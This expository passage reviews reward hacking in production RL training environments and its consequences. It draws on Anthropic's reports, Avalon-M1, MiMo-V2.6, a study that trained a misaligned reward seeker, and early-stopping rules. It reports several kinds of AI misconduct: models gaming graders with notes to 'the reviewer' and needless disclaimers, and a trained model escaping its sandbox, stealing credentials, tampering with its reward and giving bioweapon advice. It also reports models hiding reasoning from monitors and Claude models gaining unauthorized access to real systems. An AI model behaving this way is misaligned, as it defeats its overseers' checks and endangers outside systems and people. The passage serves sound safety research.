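Anthropic's reports concern training environments, the tasks and automatic checks that supply the reward when a model learns to program or use tools. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company tries to keep models from cheating in these environments. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards, and Anthropic did not detect this until late in training. The company then built monitoring tools, which grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a run.

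Anthropic's staff, possibly with the help of the tools, caught a problem in February 2026 during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments before resuming.

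By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. People had to judge every flagged case, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Some detected problems went unfixed because human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives.

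Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would weaken any monitor that reads it.

Forecasts also transfer less reliably when the set of environments changes quickly, because a simulator fitted to one set of prompts and loopholes needs new reference runs for another.

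*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the same problem in a system trained on collective rewards. Its developers audited their environments before launch, yet merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the official repair through the project's version history. The audit missed flaws that appeared only when increasingly capable agents were searching for reward.

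Xiaomi's developers tried to do that search in advance. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes sending a dedicated "hack agent" into prepared environments to look for exploits. The agent found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their cleanup procedures did not cover. They closed these and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit. This gives a forecaster a list of loopholes before the run begins, which a simulator of reward hacking needs. However, an empty search shows only that this agent found no way to exploit the environments. A policy that becomes more capable during training may find other exploits, as the larger networks did in the traffic task.

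### What changes when a model learns to hack

Missing the onset of overoptimization may do much more harm than lowering quality on the training tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be hackable. The model learned to exploit them, and its behavior changed outside them too. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack.

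The model still appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no misaligned route to a high reward. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. One of them warned that ordinary behavioral evaluations would make it very hard to tell that the model was misaligned. A gold reward averaged over such evaluations would therefore not have fallen, however often the developer measured it.

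The training mix was deliberately bad, and the attacks took place in simulations. The researchers consider the mix a plausible stand-in for a real run without Anthropic's efforts to prevent hacking, and only tentatively conclude that hacking in training is a risk factor for real incidents. Anthropic (2026) later assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

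### What the production reports say about forecasting

The companies' accounts show that serious failures passed the checks in place at the time. They don't show whether a fitted curve would have missed those failures, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published one for these runs. The accounts also cover only runs that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often performance declines smoothly and training stops in time.

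None of these developers reports using an overoptimization curve to decide when to stop training. Anthropic's rollback had the most similar effect, since it returned the model to an earlier state, but Anthropic acted in response to habits that had already appeared in the model's outputs.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tested a stopping rule of this reactive kind, using the share of statistically unusual answers to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model did substantially better than one trained with an ordinary reward model and no early stop. It also beat a model trained with a KL penalty, which restricts the policy even when it is improving.

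*EvalStop* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared hardware. It evaluates each job's model regularly, ends the job after k consecutive declines and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations, it ended about 1.5% of healthy RLHF jobs early. The simulated failures followed the curves of Gao and colleagues, with independent, normally distributed noise, so they were the smooth declines that are easiest to model.

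On a long plateau, the rule would eventually stop a job by chance. If quality is constant and the noise is independent, any four successive scores have a 1 in 24 chance of coming out in falling order, which triggers the rule at k = 3. Stopping by mistake does little harm, since a job on a plateau has little left to gain. The rule would also work after a sudden collapse, because the developer still has the checkpoint from before the fall and loses only the computing time for k more evaluations. But the rule needs an evaluation that detects the failure, and the evaluations that OpenAI ran on the GPT-4o update did not.
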